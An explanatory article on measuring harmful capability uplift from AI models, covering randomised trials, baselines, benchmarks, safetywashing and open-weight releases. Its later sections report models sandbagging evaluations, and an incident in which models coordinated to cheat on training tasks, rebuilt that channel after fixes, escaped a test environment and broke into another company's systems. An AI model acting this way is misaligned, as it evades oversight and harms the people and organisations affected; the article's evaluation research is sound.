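# Harmful capability uplift: measuring how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm

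## What harmful capability uplift means

Harmful capability uplift, or uplift for short, is how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with an AI model than with conventional tools such as search engines, published documents and ordinary software. Researchers, AI companies and governments apply the idea mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They worry most about large-scale harm from serious cyber attacks and from attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To measure uplift, researchers run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and similar people attempt it without one.

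*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines harmful capability uplift as the "marginal increase" in a person's power to cause harm that comes from using a frontier model, beyond what conventional tools make possible. "Marginal" is used in the economic sense of "additional", so the increase can be large.

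The definition has five parts (a user, a harmful task, a model, conventional tools and a difference), and changing any of them can change the result. The user matters because the same model may greatly increase what a beginner can do but add nothing for a specialist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, defines CBRN uplift in nearly the same terms but restricts it to people who are not experts in the subject. Researchers must be able to score the task, and "causing harm" is too vague to score. The result also depends heavily on where the task ends. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as a gain in the ability to "plan or execute" an attack, but their participants only wrote plans, and a person with a better plan may be no more able to carry it out.

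The model must also be specified, including its version and set-up. Vaccaro and colleagues list openly available documents, search engines and commodity software as conventional tools, and what the user could do with these alone is the baseline. Uplift is what the model adds to that baseline. A model may give accurate and alarming answers and still provide no uplift if the user could have found the same information in an hour with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more on whether it increases the harm its users can do.

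### The causal form

Uplift is a causal quantity, and researchers borrow the notation for it from the study of cause and effect in medicine and the social sciences. Take one person and one task. Let Y(1) be the outcome if that person has the model and Y(0) the outcome if the same person, at the same moment, has only conventional tools. Score success as 1 and failure as 0. That person's uplift is then

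Y(1) − Y(0).

A person cannot attempt a task both with and without the model at the same time, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes that uplift compares. The unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual.

Testing the same person first without the model and then with it mixes the model's effect with what the person learned from the first day's work. Gupta and colleagues therefore treated comparisons between groups and before-and-after comparisons as measures of different things. They used "generative uplift" for the difference between participants who planned from scratch with the model and those who planned without it. They used "revisionist uplift" for the change when participants planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. In at least one weapons domain, the two measures showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so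 a before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute for a comparison between groups.

The usual solution is to estimate the average uplift across a group rather than each person's uplift. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which has the model, or a control group, which does not. This kind of study is called a randomised controlled trial. Because chance alone decides who gets the model, the two groups should be alike, on average, in skill, patience and everything else that affects success. The control group's result can then serve as an estimate of how the treatment group would have done without the model. If people chose their own group, the keenest or most technically able might choose the model, and their success would prove little about the model's effect.

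In an invented example, 200 people attempt a task, 100 with the model and 100 without it. Six succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it. The uplift difference is 18% − 6% = 12 percentage points, and the uplift ratio for the same result is 18% ÷ 6% = 3.

On this estimate, the model produces a net increase of about 12 successes per 100 people, but no one can tell which people it helped. It might have helped 12 people and hindered none, or helped 15 and caused 3 to fail who would have succeeded without it. The counts imply only that it helped between 12 and 18 people per 100 and hindered between 0 and 6.

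Chance also affects the result, since another draw of 200 people would give slightly different counts. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95 per cent. For the invented trial, the 95 per cent interval around the 12-point difference runs from about 3 to 21 points. The result is fairly good evidence of some uplift because the interval excludes zero, but weak evidence of how much because the interval is wide. If each group had only 10 people, with 1 success against 3, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from well below zero to above 50 points.

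*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for such trials, includes a template for stating a result without overstating it. Applied to the example, it would read roughly like this: among these participants, on this task, and over the period of the study, assignment to model access raised the success rate by an estimated 12 points (interval 3 to 21) compared with a search engine alone; extending this result to other people, tasks or models would require further evidence. The wording is "assignment to model access" because some of the 100 people with access may hardly have used the model, and the 12 points measure the effect of having it available. The effect among those who used it could be larger.

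Random assignment also assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial and that no one in the control group receives it, which is hard to ensure with AI models. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift trials. They found that developers update models during studies and that AI has spread into the everyday software that control groups use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, adds that control participants may consult a commercial AI model at home. If that help improves their work, the gap between the groups narrows and the trial understates the uplift.

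### The word itself

"Uplift" presumes an improvement, but a trial may find that access to a model leaves performance unchanged or makes it worse. Paskov and colleagues therefore call "human uplift study" a misnomer, though they adopt it as the field's settled label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". That term suits statisticians better, but it loses the link to harm, and policy debate has kept "uplift".

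The word "uplift" also has other senses. Some researchers use it for any gain in human performance from AI, including a programmer's gain in speed. In a 2024 document, OpenAI used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people in the comparison. "Uplift modelling" is an older machine learning technique, unrelated to misuse, that estimates which individuals will respond most to an intervention so that an organisation can target them.

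### Where the idea came from

Randomised trials long predate concern about harmful uplift. They developed in medicine and spread to economics, the social sciences and the study of how people use computers. The notation of two outcomes per person is part of the potential outcomes framework in statistics. Until recently, researchers who studied people working with AI applied these methods almost entirely to benign tasks such as writing and medical decisions.

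The comparison with existing tools became prominent in a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which a developer cannot recall after release. Critics had shown that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that the same information was already on the internet. They argued that the proper question was marginal risk, meaning how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or earlier technologies. They drew on computer security, where analysts begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. They examined seven published analyses of misuse and judged six incomplete as evidence of added risk, but noted that this did not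 make those analyses wrong.

By then the first experiments were under way. In 2023 Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists relevant biological information, but it had no control group, so it could not show what the students would have found without the chatbots. RAND, an American research organisation, then randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. OpenAI followed in 2024 with a trial of 50 experts and 50 students, and Anthropic with one of 30 people in three groups. None of these controlled trials reported a statistically significant gain, but they were so small that they could easily have missed a real one.

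Over the same period, AI companies wrote the comparison into their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises added protection. In the texts that Vaccaro and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic to track whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy CBRN weapons. "Counterfactual" is a term from trial statistics, and using it commits OpenAI to making that comparison. "Meaningful" and "significantly" leave open how large a difference counts. Vaccaro and colleagues also complain that companies have tested these promises with incompatible tasks and scoring. In their 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues tried to settle the size of the difference in advance by defining "material" uplift as a statistically significant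 improvement that also covers at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for people who start a plan with the model and for people who revise one.

Legislators have been more cautious. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate frontier models, and that statutes in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations.

### Capability, willingness and total risk

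Uplift differs from what a model can do by itself. Suppose the model in the invented trial, working with no human participant, completes the task in 40 attempts out of 100, while the people who used it succeeded 18 times. The users failed to benefit from much of the model's ability, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or distrusted correct answers. If the model alone had also succeeded 18 times, the participants might have done little more than pass on its output. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want every trial to include an AI-alone condition as a third arm, beside the groups with and without the model.

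In the study by Gupta and colleagues, expert-level capability did not always come with material uplift. Expert reviewers rated enough of the tested model's instruction as expert-level to pass the study's threshold in all four CBRN domains, with shares ranging from 19 per cent in the biological domain to 69 per cent in the chemical. But the study found material uplift only in the radiological domain.

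Uplift also depends on a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep it from assisting with harmful requests. A model that refuses every question in a trial will produce no more uplift than a model that knows nothing, but the refusing model becomes dangerous once someone finds a way past the refusals. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers to distinguish limits of capability from refusals when they compare models, and describes tests of the risk before safeguards are applied. An uplift figure means little unless it is reported with the safeguards that were on. Anthropic's 2024 trial used two versions of its model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. Gupta and colleagues retested their model after Amazon had added protections and found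 that it no longer passed their thresholds.

A model that helps someone cause harm is not necessarily malfunctioning. Carter Musheno makes this point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A model may obediently assist a malicious user, he notes, and it may also break rules while trying to be useful. As an example of the two dangers combined, he cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Uplift in the strict sense does not cover such a case, because no malicious user gained anything.

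The most common mistake in reading an uplift figure is to treat it as a measure of total risk. A threefold increase can be a rise from 6 in 100 to 18 in 100 or from 2 in a million to 6 in a million. Risk also depends on how many people try, what stands in their way and how bad the outcome would be. Musheno describes everything an actor already has, including money, expertise, materials and access, as a ladder, and the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor as a gate. A model adds rungs to the ladder. A novice who lacks most of the ladder may gain real rungs and still not reach the gate, while a well-equipped laboratory might need only one more rung.

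Uplift on one step can leave the overall risk unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack, in which case a model that supplies information faster changes the risk little. They make a similar point about fraudulent emails. Existing filters catch many of these messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model might make a fraudster much more productive but lead to far fewer additional victims than one would expect from the uplift figure. A low uplift figure also doesn't mean that the harm itself is rare. Email fraud was common before language models existed, and it could still be common if a trial found that models provided no uplift.

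## How uplift differs from benchmark scores, and why it is proposed as a core safety measure

Developers usually release a frontier model with three other kinds of safety evidence: scores on static benchmarks, judgements from human raters, and findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from the model. All three assess what the model produces, whereas uplift concerns what a person manages to do with it. A model can therefore have an alarming benchmark score but little uplift, or a reassuring score but substantial uplift.

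### Benchmarks, raters and red-teaming

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators put the questions to the model, with no user involved, and calculate a score, such as the percentage of correct answers. The score measures how well the model handles those questions in that format. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52 per cent on one virology benchmark and human experts about 22 per cent. These scores don't measure how much further a beginner would get with one of these models than without it.

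Human raters judge the accuracy, helpfulness or harmfulness of answers that a fixed scoring rule handles badly. For instance, when Google assessed the CBRN risk of its Gemini models, it asked specialists to judge whether the models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Vaccaro and colleagues, who describe this case, object that raters only grade the answers and that nobody tries to use them. Ratings also depend on the rater, since biosecurity experts disagree widely about how much danger AI adds.

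Red-teamers start from a forbidden result and search for prompts that produce it. This shows whether a determined person can get past a model's safeguards, but the exercise usually stops once the harmful text appears. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this does not show whether anyone could act on the text. Red-team reports also rarely compare the output with what the same testers could have found through an ordinary web search.

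None of these methods tracks a person who works with a model for days or weeks. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) attributes this gap to tests that are static, assume every user has the same experience, and are often only loosely connected to what they are supposed to measure. Benchmarks usually record only the first answer, so they miss what a user can get by trying out a poor answer, telling the model what went wrong and asking again.

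### How score and uplift come apart

Suppose model A answers 90 per cent of the questions on an electrical repair benchmark correctly and model B answers 65 per cent. Beginners then attempt two repair jobs, some with A, some with B and some with only the internet. One job is replacing a phone battery, for which there are excellent free guides. The other is repairing an old amplifier that has no online manual and a fault that is easy to misdiagnose. The results below are invented.

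| | Phone battery (80% succeed without a model) | Old amplifier (10% succeed without a model) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, benchmark score 90% | 83% succeed: uplift of 3 points | 15% succeed: uplift of 5 points |
| Model B, benchmark score 65% | 82% succeed: uplift of 2 points | 35% succeed: uplift of 25 points |

Neither model adds much on the battery because four in five beginners succeed without help, so even a perfect model could add at most 20 percentage points. On the amplifier, A gives accurate answers, but beginners who have misread the fault ask it about the wrong part. B has less technical knowledge, but it prompts them for their measurements and points out the mistake, so more of them complete the task. The benchmark could not measure B's advantage because the people who wrote its questions already knew what to ask.

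A real trial produced a result close to model A's. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned each person either one of three language models or whatever help that person would normally use at home, often a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using models. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

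The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, and users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models.

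The trial gave members of the public a harmless task and used models that are now old. Someone with a harmful aim might persist longer and learn to ask better questions. The trial shows that a model can score highly without providing uplift, but not that this is usual.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a milder version of the same effect. The study turned 396 questions from a standard benchmark into conversations between a user and a model, and compared users alone, models alone and the two together. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, helped people with mathematics, but they still did worse than the model alone. On its own, GPT-4o beat the weaker model by an average of 25 percentage points, but its lead shrank to 9 points when users were involved, or to 5 when they tried each question themselves first. Users left out information that the benchmark would have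 supplied, but they also caught some of the models' errors, and the weaker model made more errors to catch. Across questions, a model's accuracy alone correlated only weakly (about 0.26) with how much it improved users' results.

### The case for a causal measure

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model would change what people can do. A benchmark score describes the model but leaves out what people could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues more generally that decisions about deployment and safety thresholds require causal evidence, not just a correlation between using AI and performing well.

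This is the main argument for making uplift a core measure, and companies have partly conceded it in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose CBRN threshold is "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. No benchmark score can show whether a model has crossed that threshold. The developer's policy describes controlled trials as the way to measure it, but the assessors marked the policy down because it gives no number for "material". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares biological evaluations and rates Anthropic's uplift trials with experts as the most relevant to risk, but notes that nobody has standardised them.

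An uplift trial measures the right kind of quantity for a release decision, but only part of what the decision needs. The trial compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. After a release, outside developers may also spend months building tools that make the model more useful, and attackers may learn from one another. Defenders get the model too, which is why CSIS recommends asking whether the same capability also strengthens defence.

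### Safetywashing

Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize benchmarks for allowing "safetywashing", which means presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. They take this criticism from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). If a larger model automatically scores better on a "safety" benchmark, its developer can advertise the higher score without having done anything to reduce risk.

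Ren and colleagues tested how often this could happen. They first gave each model a general capability score, the weighted combination of ordinary benchmark scores that varied most between models. For chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which is 1 when both rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.

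About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) showed no such link. Tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security had strong negative correlations with capability, between −0.81 and −0.88, because models lose marks on them for knowing dangerous things.

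That last result weakens safetywashing as an argument for measuring uplift. The benchmarks closest to uplift test hazardous knowledge, and a more capable model looks more dangerous on them, so its developer cannot present the extra capability as improved safety. The weakness of these tests is that they involve no user and no baseline. The safetywashing objection applies better to a company that cites improved ethics or truthfulness scores as evidence that a model is safe to release.

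Later studies confirm the problem but suggest it is less uniform. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability scores than to other scores for the same safety quality, although the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. A widely used bias test tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other bias tests. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text provided, and a model can get these wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Yet this test is often the only one for which companies publish bias results with a new commercial model. A leading test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) did measure something distinct from capability.

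The choice of scoring rule can also affect how closely a safety benchmark tracks general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools). In one, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. When the researchers scored 20 models on both kinds of record, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with results on a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often the models recognised safe records as safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. Under the benchmark's official measure, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the number of models is small.

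*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are to take harmful actions, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between safety and general ability. Evaluators therefore have to check each benchmark separately, as Ren and colleagues recommended in 2024.

Uplift trials can give false reassurance in a different way. A developer could run a trial too small or too short to detect a gain, then present the lack of a significant result as evidence of safety.

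### Objections to uplift as a core measure

Benchmarks have practical advantages over trials. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) considers uplift studies as an input for estimating risk but chooses benchmarks because they are cheap, widely available and applicable to many systems. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their whole comparison. By contrast, a laboratory trial that Active Site ran with 153 novices took a team of four more than a year, according to an account published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

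The same account disputes that trials cost much more than benchmarks. This trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for developing one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. A benchmark costs little to run again, but most become too easy for new models within months, and a trial can include another model cheaply once the organisers have recruited participants. The harder problem is that trials are slow, so the METR account proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

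Low benchmark scores can also help rule out uplift without a trial, because a model that knows much less than an expert about a dangerous subject is unlikely to teach a novice to do an expert's work. For years companies could use this reasoning to help rule out biological risk. It began to fail in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. However, a high score does not establish that a model provides uplift. The Active Site trial found no significant effect on novices' completion of its core laboratory tasks. Companies therefore need trials most when benchmarks no longer give a clear answer.

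A low benchmark score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in public evaluations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that a model may also underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises that it is in one.

Most published trials have been small, but Gupta and colleagues ran one that had 527 teams in three arms and involved 67 specialists. Trials can therefore be large, although recruiting hundreds of teams to write plans is much easier than putting them in a laboratory.

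A deeper objection is that uplift doesn't measure harm a model causes when no user intends any. The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. According to CSIS, warning signs appeared weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating. A trial comparing people with and without access to those models would have missed this behaviour. An AI-alone condition could show that a model can do such things, but not that it would do them without being asked. Uplift also leaves out bias, breaches of privacy and bad advice to well-meaning users.

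Vaccaro and colleagues can accept most of this, because they call benchmarks and red-teaming "essential" and want uplift reported alongside them. But it narrows their claim, since the case for making uplift the core measure is good for misuse by people and much weaker for AI safety as a whole.

Other criticisms concern how researchers run trials. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, praises the framework in Vaccaro and colleagues' paper but objects that it treats tasks as separate units, when a model may help with a harmful project through a series of requests that each look innocent. The reviewer adds that laboratory sessions push participants to reach their goal quickly, while a motivated attacker might work on a model for weeks.

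The first criticism applies more to red-teaming than to uplift trials. A red-teamer looking for a forbidden answer may never see one if the help arrives in harmless-looking pieces, but a trial that scores the finished work will count that help, provided the task is long enough to be broken up this way. The second criticism is more damaging because it extends the complaint about static benchmarks to any trial that lasts only an afternoon. Longer trials are possible, though harder to run. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to vary the opportunity for repeated use, and participants in the Active Site trial worked for eight weeks.

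A single uplift figure can also obscure as much detail as a single benchmark score. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a good study should measure success at several points along a procedure and record how participants used the model. If a model helps more people complete the early steps but not the whole procedure, a trial that scores only the final result will show no uplift. The early gains would still matter, because a later model might need to help with only the one remaining step.

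## The baseline: what a person could do without the model

Uplift compares people's results with and without the model, so it depends as much on the tools given to the comparison group as on the model. Suppose 20 in 100 novices complete a task with a model. If the comparison group has only a printed textbook and 2 in 100 succeed, the uplift ratio is 10. If the group has the whole internet and 10 succeed, the ratio is 2. If it can also phone a patient expert and 19 succeed, the ratio is about 1.05, and the model seems to add almost nothing.

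The textbook baseline is too weak because nobody planning harm would stop at one book, so the ratio of 10 includes help that a search engine gives for free. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against comparisons like this, which artificially lower what people achieve without AI. The expert baseline is too strong, since few people planning harm have an expert willing to help them, and it hides uplift that a real novice would get.

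*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site laboratory trial in detail. The comparison group could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers, online textbooks and video sites. The other group had the same internet access plus the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so a baseline of written material alone would have been much too weak. To imitate a novice working without outside help, the researchers blocked email and messaging and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. A real novice could post a question to strangers, though, so these restrictions may have made the baseline slightly weak.

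Expert judgement is a poor substitute for a comparison group. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the group without models would complete the core laboratory sequence, but only 6.6 per cent did. They also expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of that group grew them.

### Baselines in company policies

AI companies mostly promise in their policies to act on uplift, but they don't agree on what to measure it from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the companies' shared concern about models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources", which leaves each company to choose its own baseline.

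Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of an earlier date and no frontier AI. The framework gives 2021 as an example of that date too. For AI research, the reference year is 2024. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2021 wording may change.

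Amazon does not specify a date for its baseline. Its framework sets the threshold at material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and its one example of such a tool is internet search. Read literally, the phrase also covers rival companies' chatbots and any model that people can download, but the policy does not specify whether rival models count. If they do, Amazon's baseline gets stronger whenever another company releases a better model, and the same Amazon model could exceed the threshold one year but not the next.

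Other evaluators explicitly include AI in the baseline. CSIS recommends asking what risk a model adds compared with "the tools an actor already possesses", and likens this to the marginal-risk approach in guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2026, those tools include chatbots for almost anyone with a phone.

OpenAI judges what its model can do against what was available in 2021, but it may consider what others have released since then when deciding how heavily to protect the model. It reserves the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

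### One release or many

The difference between a fixed and a moving baseline grows with every release. Suppose 50 in 1,000 novices can complete a task with the tools of some past year, and each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did. Suppose also that the rules require extra protection once the uplift ratio reaches 2.

| Tools available | Successes per 1,000 people | Uplift over the previous row | Uplift over the fixed baseline |
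|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 50 | – | – |
| Release 1 | 65 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Release 2 | 85 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Release 3 | 110 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Release 4 | 143 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Release 5 | 186 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

Every release stays well below the limit when compared with the previous model, but the third exceeds it when compared with the fixed baseline. By the fifth, people are 3.7 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. That figure comes from multiplying the five increases (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7), which is valid as long as the people, the task and the scoring stay the same. Any limit above 1.3 would have the same defect, because each release would stay below it when compared with its predecessor, no matter how many releases there were.

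The five models in the table could come from five different companies, and each company could truthfully report that its model added little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

Comparisons between successive models are also unreliable because small differences take large trials to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 successes per 1,000, but only about 85 in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 186. A company that ran an ordinary-sized trial against last year's model would most likely find no significant difference, even if the risk was growing.

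Even so, a company can't tell from the fixed baseline whether withholding a new model would protect anyone. Suppose a sixth company has a model exactly as capable as release 5. Its uplift against the fixed baseline is 3.7, well over the limit, but withholding it would protect nobody, because anyone who wants that much help can already get it. The company can see this only by comparing the model with today's alternatives. Against a fixed baseline, every competent model will eventually exceed the limit, including models that add nothing to what people can already do.

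That argument assumes the two models are equally easy to misuse. If release 5 refuses harmful requests and its company monitors users, while the sixth model has no such safeguards, the sixth gives an attacker something new even though the two models are equally capable. A company that uses a rival's model as its baseline therefore has to show what an attacker could get from that model in practice, which is harder than citing its benchmark scores.

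Another weakness of the fixed baseline is that published research and ordinary software have also improved since 2021. Someone who would have failed then but succeeds today may owe part of that success to these improvements rather than to AI.

Reporting both figures makes sense because they inform different decisions. The ratio of 1.3 is relevant to whether to release this particular model, while the ratio of 3.7 is relevant to how much protection society needs against everyone who now has such models, which no single company decides. One trial could produce both ratios by comparing people with no AI, people with the best model already available and people with the new one, although comparing the two models would still require the larger groups.

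### Open-weight models

The choice of baseline matters especially for open-weight models, because users can train them not to refuse requests. In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI made the kind of comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had called for.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most that a skilled and well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss. They trained a copy to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology and cyber security tasks, then compared it with existing models. They gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene once the model was out.

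In biology, the specially trained copy was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, it beat all three open rivals by a statistically significant margin. But on most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, without web browsing. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained copy also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold.

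OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used these results to assess the model against both a fixed and a current baseline before its release. For the fixed baseline, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to the High threshold, which it defines against the tools of 2021, and concluded that even its own best methods had not done so. For the current baseline, it asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and thought this unlikely. OpenAI relied on tests of models alone, and no one measured what a person could do with gpt-oss.

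The current baseline was also imperfect. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training or tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added beyond them. The comparison with o3 has the opposite problem, because it used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from the public version. An attacker who got less than that from o3 would gain more from gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

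Wallace and colleagues accept that releasing gpt-oss may have added a small amount of new biological capability. The model then became part of the baseline for the next open-weight model. Small additions like this compound, as in the table, and they are permanent.

The choice between these baselines matters more the further open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at about three months for October 2025, and at six to seven months for cyber security in October 2026.

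The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the analysis, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting services that may degrade the models' performance.

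If a developer now published the weights of a model equal to the best closed one, the release would provide almost no uplift compared with all existing models, but at least several months' worth of progress compared with existing open-weight models. A determined user could also remove any safeguards it had. The right comparison depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. Closed models belong in the baseline if attackers can easily get past those safeguards. If the safeguards hold, including closed models hides most of what the release would change, because attackers can't currently use those models to cause harm.

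### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

A trial with an AI-free baseline must keep the comparison group from using AI, which has become difficult. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so someone told to use only a search engine may be using a language model without choosing to. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, but a quarter of the comparison group uses it undetected and benefits just as much. That group's success rate rises to 15 per cent, so the trial reports an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 20, and a ratio of 2 instead of 3.

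Hong and colleagues tried to keep the comparison group from using AI. Participants worked only during supervised hours, on laptops and phones that the study supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked the AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search results. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the rules banned studying at home. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Some others may have used AI without admitting it, but AI use would have had to be far more common than reported to hide a large effect.

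People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) had this problem in its studies of experienced open-source developers. The developers did their normal work, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In the first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR began a second study that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

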